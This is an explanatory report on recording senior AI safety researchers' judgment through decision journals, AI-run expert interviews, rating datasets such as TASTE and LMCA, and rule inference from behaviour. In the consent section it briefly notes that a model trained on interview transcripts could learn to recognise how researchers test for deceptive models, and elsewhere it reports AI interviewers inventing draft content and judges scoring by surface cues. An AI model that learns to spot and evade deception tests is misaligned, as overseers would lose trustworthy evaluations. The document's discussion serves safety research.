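Other public writing is further from a decision journal. Daniel Tan's *Notes* (2026) contains dated reflections on research craft, including one on "fake prerequisites", steps that seem necessary before a task can begin but aren't. Tan had already drawn these lessons when he selected them for readers, so they don't show what he expected beforehand.

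### What a journal misses

Researchers can't list options they never noticed. If nobody had thought of honest mistakes, the entry on the detector would have looked just as thorough. A second researcher could read the same background and list their own options before seeing the entry. Any option on only one list is worth discussing. If seniors regularly list useful options that juniors miss, that is evidence of judgment the forecasts don't capture.

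Who will read a journal also affects what people write in it. Kwa's was public, which may have discouraged blunt remarks about colleagues. Someone whose manager reads the scores can improve them by forecasting only easy questions. Mellers and colleagues let people choose their questions, but corrected for difficulty by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question. A research group could make the same comparison by having everyone write a forecast before a colleague reveals a result, which takes a minute and also produces many more forecasts per person.

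Outcomes are hardest to learn for projects that nobody starts. A researcher who rejects every idea they give less than a 30% chance of working will never find out whether the real chance was 60%. The group could run one in ten of the small experiments it rejects, chosen at random. For large projects, it can only wait to see whether someone else tries the idea.

A journal stops people from changing their explanation later, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons they record are the real ones. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment gave wrong explanations immediately after choosing, so their errors didn't come from hindsight.

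### Logs from AI coding agents

Researchers who run experiments through AI coding agents now produce another kind of record without trying to. The agent's software can save a dated log of each session, with the researcher's instructions, the commands the agent ran and the output. The log includes failed runs and shows what the researcher asked to see first. If the senior researcher had told an agent to display fifty honest answers before calculating any score, the log would show it, even if the researcher later forgot.

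But the log contains reasons only if the researcher typed them, and it rarely contains a forecast or a rejected option. It also leaves out whatever the researcher thought about in a meeting or on a walk. People may not want to share it, since it may include confidential code and careless remarks.

A short journal entry could supply most of what is missing. Product on Purpose wrote its template as instructions for an AI agent to produce a dated entry with a predicted outcome, a confidence level and a review date. An agent could ask the researcher for these before starting any run that will take more than a day, then fill in the result afterwards. If it asked before every run, researchers would soon enter anything just to dismiss the question.

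## Using AI to interview experts

An agent that asks a researcher for a forecast before a long run is conducting a short interview. In a longer one, it could ask what the researcher noticed, which options they rejected and what would have changed their mind, as in the critical decision method. The researcher wouldn't have to wait for a human interviewer who understands the field.

### How an AI interview works

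The software engineer Martin Fowler describes the simplest version in *Interrogatory LLM* (2026). He prompts a language model to interview him until it has enough information to write a report for some later task. He tells it to ask only one question at a time, but found that it needed frequent reminders. The model can also interview a second expert to check the report, which may suit people who find it hard to review a document.

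Larger systems plan the interview in advance. Anthropic (2025) built Anthropic Interviewer, which drafts questions from a research goal. Researchers edit the draft, the tool interviews each participant by chat for 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers then use it to analyse the transcripts.

The hard part is choosing the next question. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, split the work between three AI agents. One talks to the interviewee. Another takes notes and tracks which planned subtopics the answers have covered. Every two turns, a third simulates several ways the conversation could continue and recommends the most promising. They score a whole interview as

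U = αC − βL + γE

where *C* is how many planned subtopics the answers covered, *E* is how many relevant themes the interviewee raised that nobody had planned for, and *L* is the number of questions after the first ten. Their tests had 48 planned subtopics and used α = 1/48, β = 1/72 and γ = 1/24. Covering a planned subtopic was therefore worth one and a half extra questions, and an unplanned theme was worth three. Interviews about research judgment should probably value unplanned themes even more, because the planned questions cover only what somebody already knew to ask.

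SparkMe's standard for a complete answer is less suitable. It requires a situation, a task, an action and a result. The senior researcher's short first account of the detector decision had all four, so an interviewer using this standard could move on without hearing about the page of honest answers. A better standard would also require the researcher to say what they noticed and what they decided against.

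In the last step, the expert corrects a draft. In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento describe ASK, a system they built for a consulting firm. After each of the employee's answers, one agent updates the draft and another scores it from 0 to 5 on each of a list of requirements. ASK keeps asking questions until the draft scores at least 4 on every requirement. The employee then corrects the text and can lock any passage to prevent further changes.

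The firm's consultants were supposed to write a report every three months, but had submitted only a quarter of the 1,200 expected in a year. Twelve employees who used ASK took 94 minutes on average to write a report, compared with four to five hours by hand. An AI judge gave their reports 6.84 out of 10, against 6.47 for reports that a senior employee had labelled high quality. The judge was the same model that wrote the ASK reports, so the grade is weaker evidence than the time saved.

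Users also found some invented content in the drafts, and seven of the twelve locked the entire section about their tasks to make ASK move on. Without a lock, a tired expert might make up a reason to get to the next question, so an AI interviewer should accept "I don't know" as a complete answer.

### Cost, patience and scale

Critical decision interviews take many hours of a skilled interviewer's time. Anthropic's AI interviewing tool ran 1,250 interviews in its first test, and Anthropic has since used it with almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. Everyone in a study gets questions from the same plan, and experts can make repeated corrections without a human interviewer present.

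AI safety has few senior researchers, so the main benefit of AI interviewers would be interviewing the same people more often. A 15-minute interview every week would take each researcher 13 hours a year and cover about 50 decisions. The interviews would also record suspicions that turned out to be wrong, and each could happen on the day of the decision, before hindsight affects the researcher's account.

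### What the interviewer doesn't know

A good interviewer notices odd answers. Suppose the senior researcher explains that 96% looked too high for so little data. A colleague might remember that the same researcher accepted a score of 97% from a smaller dataset last month, and ask what was different. A current AI model was probably trained on more published research than the colleague has read, but it has no record of last month's decision unless somebody gives it the notes.

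Software developers face a similar problem when they interview clients about what a program should do. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests AI models on such interviews, reports that their skills are limited and uneven, and suggests giving them an explicit map of the topics to cover. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes a system that builds such a map from descriptions of the field and uses it to choose questions. A map for safety research could list common confounds, such as answer length, so that the model asks about them, but it couldn't include a confound that nobody had thought of.

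Text also limits what an interview can record. A microbiologist told Anthropic's tool that, with one bacterial strain, various steps had to start when the cells reached particular colours. The colour differences had to be seen to be understood, and people seldom wrote them down. The interview showed that this knowledge existed but did not capture it. So if a researcher says that a graph looked wrong, the interviewer should at least save the graph.

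An AI interviewer can also suggest an answer that the interviewee then repeats. In an example published with SparkMe, the interviewer suggested that a simulated interviewee think of AI as a "stress test" for their reasoning, and the interviewee replied that they used AI as a deliberate stress test. Anugraha and colleagues found very few leading questions in their interviews with people, but experts who can't fully explain a choice may be especially likely to accept a phrase they are offered.

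### Comparisons with human interviewers

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of AI and human interviewers. It randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer about times they had needed help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer used the same question guide. The analysis covers 41 interviews, which typically lasted a little under half an hour.

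| Measure | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Participant's text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer clearly collected more text. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage in specificity of about 0.7 points. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took about 39, so typing slowed the humans in a way that a spoken interview wouldn't.

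Some features of the study favoured the AI and others the humans. The human interviewers were trained but were not experts. The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own equipment, far weaker than the best available, and Guven and colleagues discarded the AI's four interviews from the first day because it malfunctioned. More importantly, students can easily describe a time when they needed help, so the study provides little evidence about getting experts to explain something they have never put into words.

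Other comparisons have similar limits. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that AI interviewers covered more themes than human ones in three of four blocks of questions about consumers' habits and views of brands. Humans got deeper answers in the short block on how people used the products and felt about them. Roudiere and Lento summarise a test in which an AI interviewer gathering software requirements made errors about as often as trained humans and found roughly 70% of the intended requirements. Those interviews were simulated and had a known list of right answers, which doesn't exist for research judgment.

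SparkMe's trial with human participants compared it only with another AI interviewer. The 70 workers in the trial rated SparkMe higher for depth, 4.06 out of 5 against 3.09. Anugraha and colleagues still regard expert human interviewers as the gold standard.

In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach also compared "AI-led" interviews with human ones, but there ChatGPT answered the questions in place of an expert. They interviewed ChatGPT and two human experts about a role-playing game, then turned the answers into ontologies, which are formal maps of a field's concepts and how they relate. The ChatGPT interviews were faster and more structured. Ontologies made by AI were more standardised than those made by people but missed a lot of the information.

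The *Semantic Web* journal rejected the paper. Its reviewers objected to the tiny sample, the use of only one subject and one model, and a reference ontology built by a different method from the ontologies it was used to evaluate. One reviewer suggested testing the AI as the interviewer rather than as the expert. Replacing the expert wouldn't work for capturing senior judgment, because a model can't report what a particular researcher noticed last week.

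### Systems for keeping a retiring expert's knowledge

The energy industry expects many experienced engineers to retire at about the same time. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system to preserve what they know. Experts would give structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, think aloud while solving problems, and hand over reports and emails. An AI model would extract facts, decision rules, warning signs and lessons, and the expert would check each one before it entered a database. Successors could then ask questions in a chat and see which item each answer came from.

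This is only a design. Cervera plans to have the experts rate the system's answers for accuracy, and to compare how quickly new staff become productive with and without it. The ratings would show whether the system repeats the expert faithfully, and the comparison comes closer to measuring whether successors make better decisions. But the pilot would involve only 5 to 10 people, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Roudiere and Lento did not test how readers used the ASK reports either.

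The closest evidence comes from customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites a rollout in which more than 5,000 workers received an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained the most. But the assistant learned from what people did rather than from interviews, and support workers find out within minutes whether an answer helped. These results are a reason to test successors' decisions in research, but they are weak evidence about what the test would find.

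### A protocol for the deception detector

None of these studies included interviews with AI safety researchers about their research decisions. The 125 scientists in Anthropic's test came from more than 50 disciplines, and they answered questions about how they used AI. An interview about the detector could take place on 3 March, the day the senior researcher chose the test and a week before the new score arrived. The interviewer would have the slides, the data, and notes on earlier projects.

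| Stage | Question | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Account | What happened, starting before the meeting? | The researcher chooses what to include |
| Cues | What were you looking at when you began to worry? | Asked before showing any files, to avoid suggesting an answer |
| Challenge | You accepted 97% from a smaller dataset last month. What was different? | Tests the stated reason against an earlier choice |
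| Changed facts | Would you still run the test if some honest answers had been wrong? | Finds where the reason stops applying |
| Correction | Which sentences in this draft are not what you meant? | Removes invented content |

The challenge stage borrows from *Elenchus* (2026), a system in which an AI model disputes an expert's claims and the expert's replies become the record. The draft should label each reason as volunteered, given after a prompt, or suggested by the interviewer. Later readers could then give less weight to reasons the interviewer suggested.

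A small trial could compare an AI interviewer with a human one. Ten researchers could each choose four recent decisions. The AI would interview them about two, picked at random, and a person trained in the critical decision method would cover the other two. Junior colleagues would each read either the AI's records or the human's, then predict what those researchers would do with several new detectors. If the AI's records led to equally good predictions, the cheaper method would be good enough for recording how these researchers make decisions, though the trial wouldn't test whether those decisions are good.

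### Consent, confidentiality and ownership

People may be reluctant to take part. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in fields such as sales and human resources completed a simulated work task. An AI model turned their work into reusable instructions, and they decided whether to let others use the material. They were less willing to share it with AI systems than with human professionals, and feared losing control or being replaced. Those who agreed to AI use shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning, so interview transcripts may be among the hardest records to obtain. Participants expected to share more if they kept some control and received credit.

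If a model were trained on a transcript of a senior researcher explaining how they catch deceptive models, it could learn to recognise their tests. Nobody has shown that this happens, but an interview programme could avoid the risk by keeping such transcripts out of training data.

The terms of a public tool may not allow this. Anthropic lists model training among the possible uses of interview responses, and may share the responses with outside researchers or journalists. For sessions from 23 March 2026, publication and sharing depended, where applicable, on choices participants made during the session. The tool was available only on consumer accounts, so it was a poor place to discuss unreleased work.

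A laboratory could run the interviewer on its own servers, as Guven et al. and Roudiere and Lento did. Both teams used fairly small models, which are less likely to notice an odd answer, although Guven et al. note that the gap with commercial systems is narrowing.

Ownership matters most when the researcher leaves. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that the organisation keeps an AI system shaped by the person's judgment, while the person loses access to it. If the interviews are in a searchable database that records who supplied what, somebody can find and remove one person's contributions. Once a company has trained a model on the interviews, nobody can reliably separate or delete one person's influence. Cervera promises experts the right to erase everything derived from their contributions, which is realistic for a database but much less so for a trained model.

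Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording the source of each item from the start and having a working exit procedure. An agreement with a safety researcher could let them take general methods but not project details when they leave, and require separate permission for training.

### Experts who perform for the record

Even a willing expert may describe how they would like to work instead of how they do. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly assisted them and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. When Anthropic analyzed conversations with its model Claude, it found a roughly even split. Anthropic considers it possible that participants misdescribed their work, but the samples differed, so the gap doesn't prove this.

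Nearly 97% of participants also felt that the interview had captured their thoughts well. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports high satisfaction with an interviewer that adjusts its questions to the participant's expertise. These ratings don't establish that the accounts are accurate, because an expert can be satisfied with a flattering one.

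As with a decision journal, a researcher who expects managers or journalists to read the transcript has more reason to give respectable explanations. They might say "The score looked too high" when the real reason was "I don't trust that team's data". The researcher could keep a private version and decide later what to release. Project logs could confirm dates and actions, but not an unstated dislike of another team.

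## Recording judgment as ratings of proposals and arguments

A senior researcher who can't explain how they choose projects can still say which of two proposals is better, just as a witness who can't describe a face can often say which of two photographs looks more like it. The researcher doesn't have to give a reason, so they have no need to invent one. If the proposals are anonymous, they also can't mark one down because they distrust the team.

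Ratings are also easy to use as a test. Someone can hide some of the ratings, ask a newcomer or an AI model to predict them, and count the correct answers. But one person's ratings might mostly reflect their mood at the time. The usual check is rater agreement, which is how often two experts, judging separately, prefer the same item. Two people choosing at random between two items would agree 50% of the time.

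Two datasets now contain safety researchers' ratings. One covers proposals for experiments and the other covers arguments. The raters agreed much better about arguments.

### Rating research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety experiments. It began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to each one. The team added more questions, kept 45 in total, and had Claude draft 80 proposals for each.

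Several rounds of filtering left three proposals per question, or 135 in all. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the 93 human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this raised quality but reduced novelty. Raters were therefore less likely to see ideas unlike any of the human proposals, and good judgment might matter most for those ideas.

The raters were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, recruited through MATS and the research centre Constellation. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. Each first scored every proposal alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each revised their own scores. This took each rater about ten minutes per proposal, and all the raters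 together roughly 90 hours for the whole dataset.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers initially agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among those who still felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals, but overall agreement fell slightly. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 80%.

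Where raters were confident, the conversation may have added something beyond averaging. Averaging the confident raters' original scores with their partners' gave 57%. In conversation, one person can also point out that the other has misread a proposal.

For the final test, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair if a rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

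Baig and colleagues estimated how well another researcher would do by taking a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checking whether the higher score went to the same proposal. It did in 77% of the 85 proposal pairs without ties. Agreement was 83% across 50 proposal pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

These figures are probably somewhat high, because the team chose its filters partly for raising agreement on these same ratings. It reported 24 combinations of confidence, discussion stage, type of pair and score gap, and the final test uses the two with the highest agreement. Some of that advantage will be luck, so applying the same filters to newly collected proposals would give a fairer estimate.

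### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions, and an AI model summarised 129 disagreements and sorted them by main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
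| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. This researcher thought it was a simple first step and had not seen any papers on it. Their partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred an idea suggested by earlier work. After talking, the first researcher gave the two proposals the same score, but the two researchers still had different favourites. They knew different papers and also valued novelty differently, so an AI model that had to name one main cause of their disagreement would have had trouble, which makes the percentages rough.

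### How well models predict the researchers' choices

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so most models were indistinguishable from chance and their ranking means little.

Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so they strongly influence the scores. The right-hand column leaves out every pair containing any of them.

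| Judge | All 92 pairs | The 52 pairs without the four commonest proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 44% |

The gap between the researchers and the best model shrinks from 17 points to 8 without those four proposals. The comparison also favours people, who discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, while the models made their choices alone.

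Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same one. The raters' instructions, which the models also received, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs, though there were only 18 of them. A junior researcher might also choose the proposal that does exactly what the brief asked for, when the field would learn more from one that departed from it.

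Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that it already had some of the relevant knowledge. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular rater's choice and 62% when asked which proposal it thought was better.

The team tried to teach models the researchers' taste by putting examples of their scores, rankings and comments into the prompt, then tested the models on other questions. Adding examples to the written instructions raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66%, the highest of these scores, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%.

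Models' explanations of their choices show that they often learned from the examples which techniques and settings a particular rater liked. One model described a rater as a cautious scorer who marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data, then used this to choose between two new proposals. This looks like surface imitation, although some of a person's taste may consist of such preferences. A researcher who has seen three projects fail because of poor synthetic data has good reason to be wary of a fourth that depends on it. The model had only the rater's scores and a few comments, so it could copy the wariness but not tell when it was unjustified.

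### Rating arguments

Many safety questions have no experiment that could settle them in time. *LMCA* (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of expert ratings of arguments about such questions, including many in philosophy. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) starts from the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, two people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that some objections to it are stronger than others.

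Each item consists of a position, which is a short argument or a longer essay, and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
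| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone believes that *X* and *Y* are independent and each 50% likely, and that either would make *Z* true, so *Z* is 75% likely. If *X* is false, the chance of *Z* falls to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of *X* has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves their belief in *X*, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance of *Z* then falls from 75% to 62.5%, a drop of one sixth.

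One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts, which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". All three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, because the position would fail if the critique were right, but between 0 and 0.1 for strength, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, since anyone who accepts that all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true must accept that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The raters gave this critique 1 for strength and at least 0.95 overall.

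Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall. It recognised a well-known fallacy but did not check whether the premise committed it. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure.

In the same scheme, the position for the invented deception detector would be that its 96% score shows it recognises deception. Under the instructions for raters, a critique that only says "there may be confounds" should score almost nothing for strength, because it would apply to any result. A critique pointing out that every honest answer in the data was also true would score highly. The ratings therefore reward specific suspicions, but raters only have to recognise them once someone has written them down.

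### The size of LMCA and the agreement between its raters

The paper, dated September 2025 and published in July 2026, describes a dataset of 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings from six people. Emery Cooper had rated 946 of the critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, had rated 211. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

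Rating arguments took longer than rating proposals. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the November 2025 announcement of an early version of the dataset, each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

To test agreement, four to six people separately rated 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues measured the average gap between each person's ratings and the group's final average, where 0 means identical ratings. Individual gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and from 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, had a gap of 0.17. Each person's ratings are part of the average, which makes the human gaps slightly too small, but people still did much better than GPT-5.

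Most large disagreements happened because raters read the position or critique differently, or differed on how much detail a critique needed to count as a refutation. The raters narrowed nearly all of these gaps to 0.3 or less. Some raters who held opposite views on a question still agreed closely on how strong a critique was, which supports the idea behind the dataset.

Several things could explain why people agreed more about arguments than about proposals. Most of what a rater needs to judge an argument is on the page, while judging a proposal requires predicting how an experiment will turn out. The LMCA raters also worked closely together, and bad critiques are often obviously bad. The higher agreement was on judging objections, which is only part of research judgment. Agreement was poor on choosing projects, the part people usually mean by taste.

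### How well models match the ratings of arguments

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

Cooper and colleagues combine the LMCA score with two others to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. One measures whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent, for example whether it ever assigns *A* a lower probability than *A* and *B* together. The other is based on 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, most of them by Oesterheld. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the others 20% each. A score of 85 on LMCA and perfect scores on the other two would give a ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

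In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year. Because 40% of the index isn't based on expert ratings, the score doesn't measure how closely Opus 5 matches the raters. Fable 5, for instance, already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Opus 5 led the index but scored no better than chance on the proposals, which again suggests that the two tasks require different abilities.

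Another measure based on the same ratings takes pairs of critiques of one position and penalises a model for ranking them in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when Cooper rated them further apart. Random guessing gives an error of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest error in the paper, at 0.080. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about later work on the same dataset, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests may have used different critiques, so their results are only roughly comparable.

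### Scoring well for the wrong reasons

Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could do well on LMCA without judging any arguments. Critiques written by AI models are disproportionately weak, while long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. A model could therefore learn to rate critiques higher for length and a human style. The people rating the critiques weren't told who had written them, but they could often tell when a model had, so the same cues may have influenced their ratings.

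*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides a partial check. It describes fine-tuning (further training) an openly available model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on LMCA's expert ratings. On critiques the model had not seen, this brought its ratings closer to the experts' and closed about half of its gap with Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from rejecting weak critiques, especially model-written ones. On one set of test critiques, the original Qwen scored 29% of the worst model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, while the trained version scored none of them that high.

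A model that had simply learned to distrust AI prose would also show this result, but the gain persisted on reworded critiques, so it can't depend only on particular phrases. Results on critiques translated into Mandarin were mixed, although longer training seemed to help. Rewording may leave other cues intact, such as the number of points a critique makes. A stricter test would compare critiques of similar length from the same kind of author, so that a model couldn't succeed by guessing who wrote them. Doing this well would require more positions in the dataset with both good and bad critiques.

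### What low agreement means

If researchers agree on only 53% of proposals, there may be no shared judgment to record, but the low agreement could also have other explanations.

The raters might share a standard and apply it badly. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong.

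| Agreement between raters | Chance that each rater is right |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

Agreement of 53% is therefore compatible with raters having some skill. On these assumptions, someone who always picked the better proposal would match the researchers' choices on 87% of the final pairs, so a model could in principle score above the 77% people score. The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, though, because shared training can also produce agreement.

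There is direct evidence that ratings are noisy. Misreadings, confusing text and uncertainty about the question together account for 28% of the disagreements about proposals. In the LMCA test, Cooper checked most of the ratings again before any discussion, with models' ratings available for comparison, and the gap from the group's final average fell by about a third, from 0.12 to 0.08. Anyone collecting ratings could measure noise with little effort by asking each person to rate some items again a month later. How often people agree with their own earlier ratings is a rough upper limit on how often two raters can be expected to agree with each other.

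Differences in expectations account for another 23% of the disagreements about proposals. For example, two researchers might rate a proposal to build a better deception detector. One gives it a 4, expecting detectors that work on today's models to work on the next generation. The other gives it a 2, expecting them to fail. Both might be reasoning well, and both might give it a 4 if they knew that detectors would carry over. Each rater could record this expectation as a forecast, as in a decision journal, and then rate the proposal twice, once assuming the detector carries over and once assuming it doesn't. If the researchers agree on both ratings, they share a standard and differ only about a fact, which someone may eventually be able to check.

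The main evidence against a common judgment is that 21% of disagreements are about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. One researcher may care more about a small, certain result than another does. More careful reading won't remove this difference, and averaging their preferences would produce one that neither holds. Their records should therefore stay separate, as with interviews.

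Judging by these shares, most of the disagreement seems to come from things that better methods could reduce or record. But an AI model sorted the disagreements, and 19% of them fit none of the categories. As a next step, Baig and colleagues recommend using raters who have more time and know the subfield, but nobody has yet shown that this raises agreement on proposals well above 68%.

### Whose judgment the ratings contain

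The LMCA ratings are mostly Cooper's judgment. One careful person applies the instructions more consistently than a changing group, and other people's ratings show that Cooper is usually close to the consensus. One exception is a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. Three raters gave the critique 0.70 or more overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. This was one of the few large disagreements that remained after the long discussion, and the raters differed over how intuitive they found an example. Most critiques in the dataset were rated only by Cooper, so similar disagreements about them would go unnoticed.

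A model that matched these ratings perfectly would have learned how Cooper judges arguments, including Cooper's intuitions about freedom. Its training examples would mostly be about general philosophy and politics. In November 2025, only a small minority of the critiques concerned AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more of these.

The preferences between proposals come from more people than LMCA's ratings do, but only six of the ten researchers set the preferred answers for the final 92 pairs. One set 38 of them and another set 27, so two people account for 71%. The others contributed less because the filters kept only strong opinions with large score gaps, which some people rarely express. A cautious rater with excellent judgment could have had no influence on the answers.

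The raters were also not especially senior. They had six months to four years of experience, which is respectable in such a young field, but the instructions told them to reserve the top score for ideas worthy of an experienced full-time researcher, and some of them were not yet experienced full-time researchers themselves. In a separate comparison, raters preferred rewritten human proposals to AI-written ones only about half the time. Agreement between raters was also about 50%, and there was no discussion stage, so the AI's proposals may have been as good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the difference.

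In a small trial in December 2025, the dataset team generated 40 proposals with an AI system and entered its two favourites in a real selection meeting without saying that an AI had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. The human-written proposals may just have been better, but the result hints that other judges might choose differently, which is a reason not to treat one group's favourites as the field's.

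Researchers with ten years of experience could rate the same 92 pairs without seeing the existing answers. If they agreed with one another more than the original ten did, that would be evidence of a senior judgment worth recording. If they agreed no more often, their extra experience would not have given them a shared standard, at least for proposals of this kind. In either case, the dataset should keep every rating, along with a code for the rater, their years of experience and their areas of expertise, because individual ratings can't be recovered from an average.

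## Inferring an expert's unspoken rules from what the expert does

Ratings show what an expert prefers but not why. The same is true of most records of an expert's work, such as replies to clients and changes to code. An AI model could read a few hundred of these, each paired with the situation that prompted it, and look for a pattern. It could then write the pattern as rules for newcomers, or skip the rules and suggest what the expert would probably do next.

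Inferring rules from behaviour is attractive because the expert doesn't have to explain anything. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment gave wrong reasons for their choice of stockings, but counting the choices showed that the stockings' position mattered. Nobody seems to have tried this approach with AI safety researchers. The best evidence comes from maths tutors and customer-support staff, and one large project has tried to learn from the decisions of machine-learning researchers.

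### What expert tutors do and what they say they do

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reuses 700 extracts from real maths lessons with young children. Each extract ends with a child's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In one, a child says that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, has ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

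An earlier team had used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework, in which the tutor infers the type of error, picks a strategy from a list, and identifies the intention behind it from another list. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the extracts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to compare the novice and expert replies and write down the decisions that experts make before replying. Its eight steps included acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions, giving an example and ending with encouragement.

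In one study, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Replies written with the interview framework averaged 0.47 points higher than replies written without guidance. Those written with the eight steps averaged 0.72 points higher, about a quarter of a point above the interview framework.

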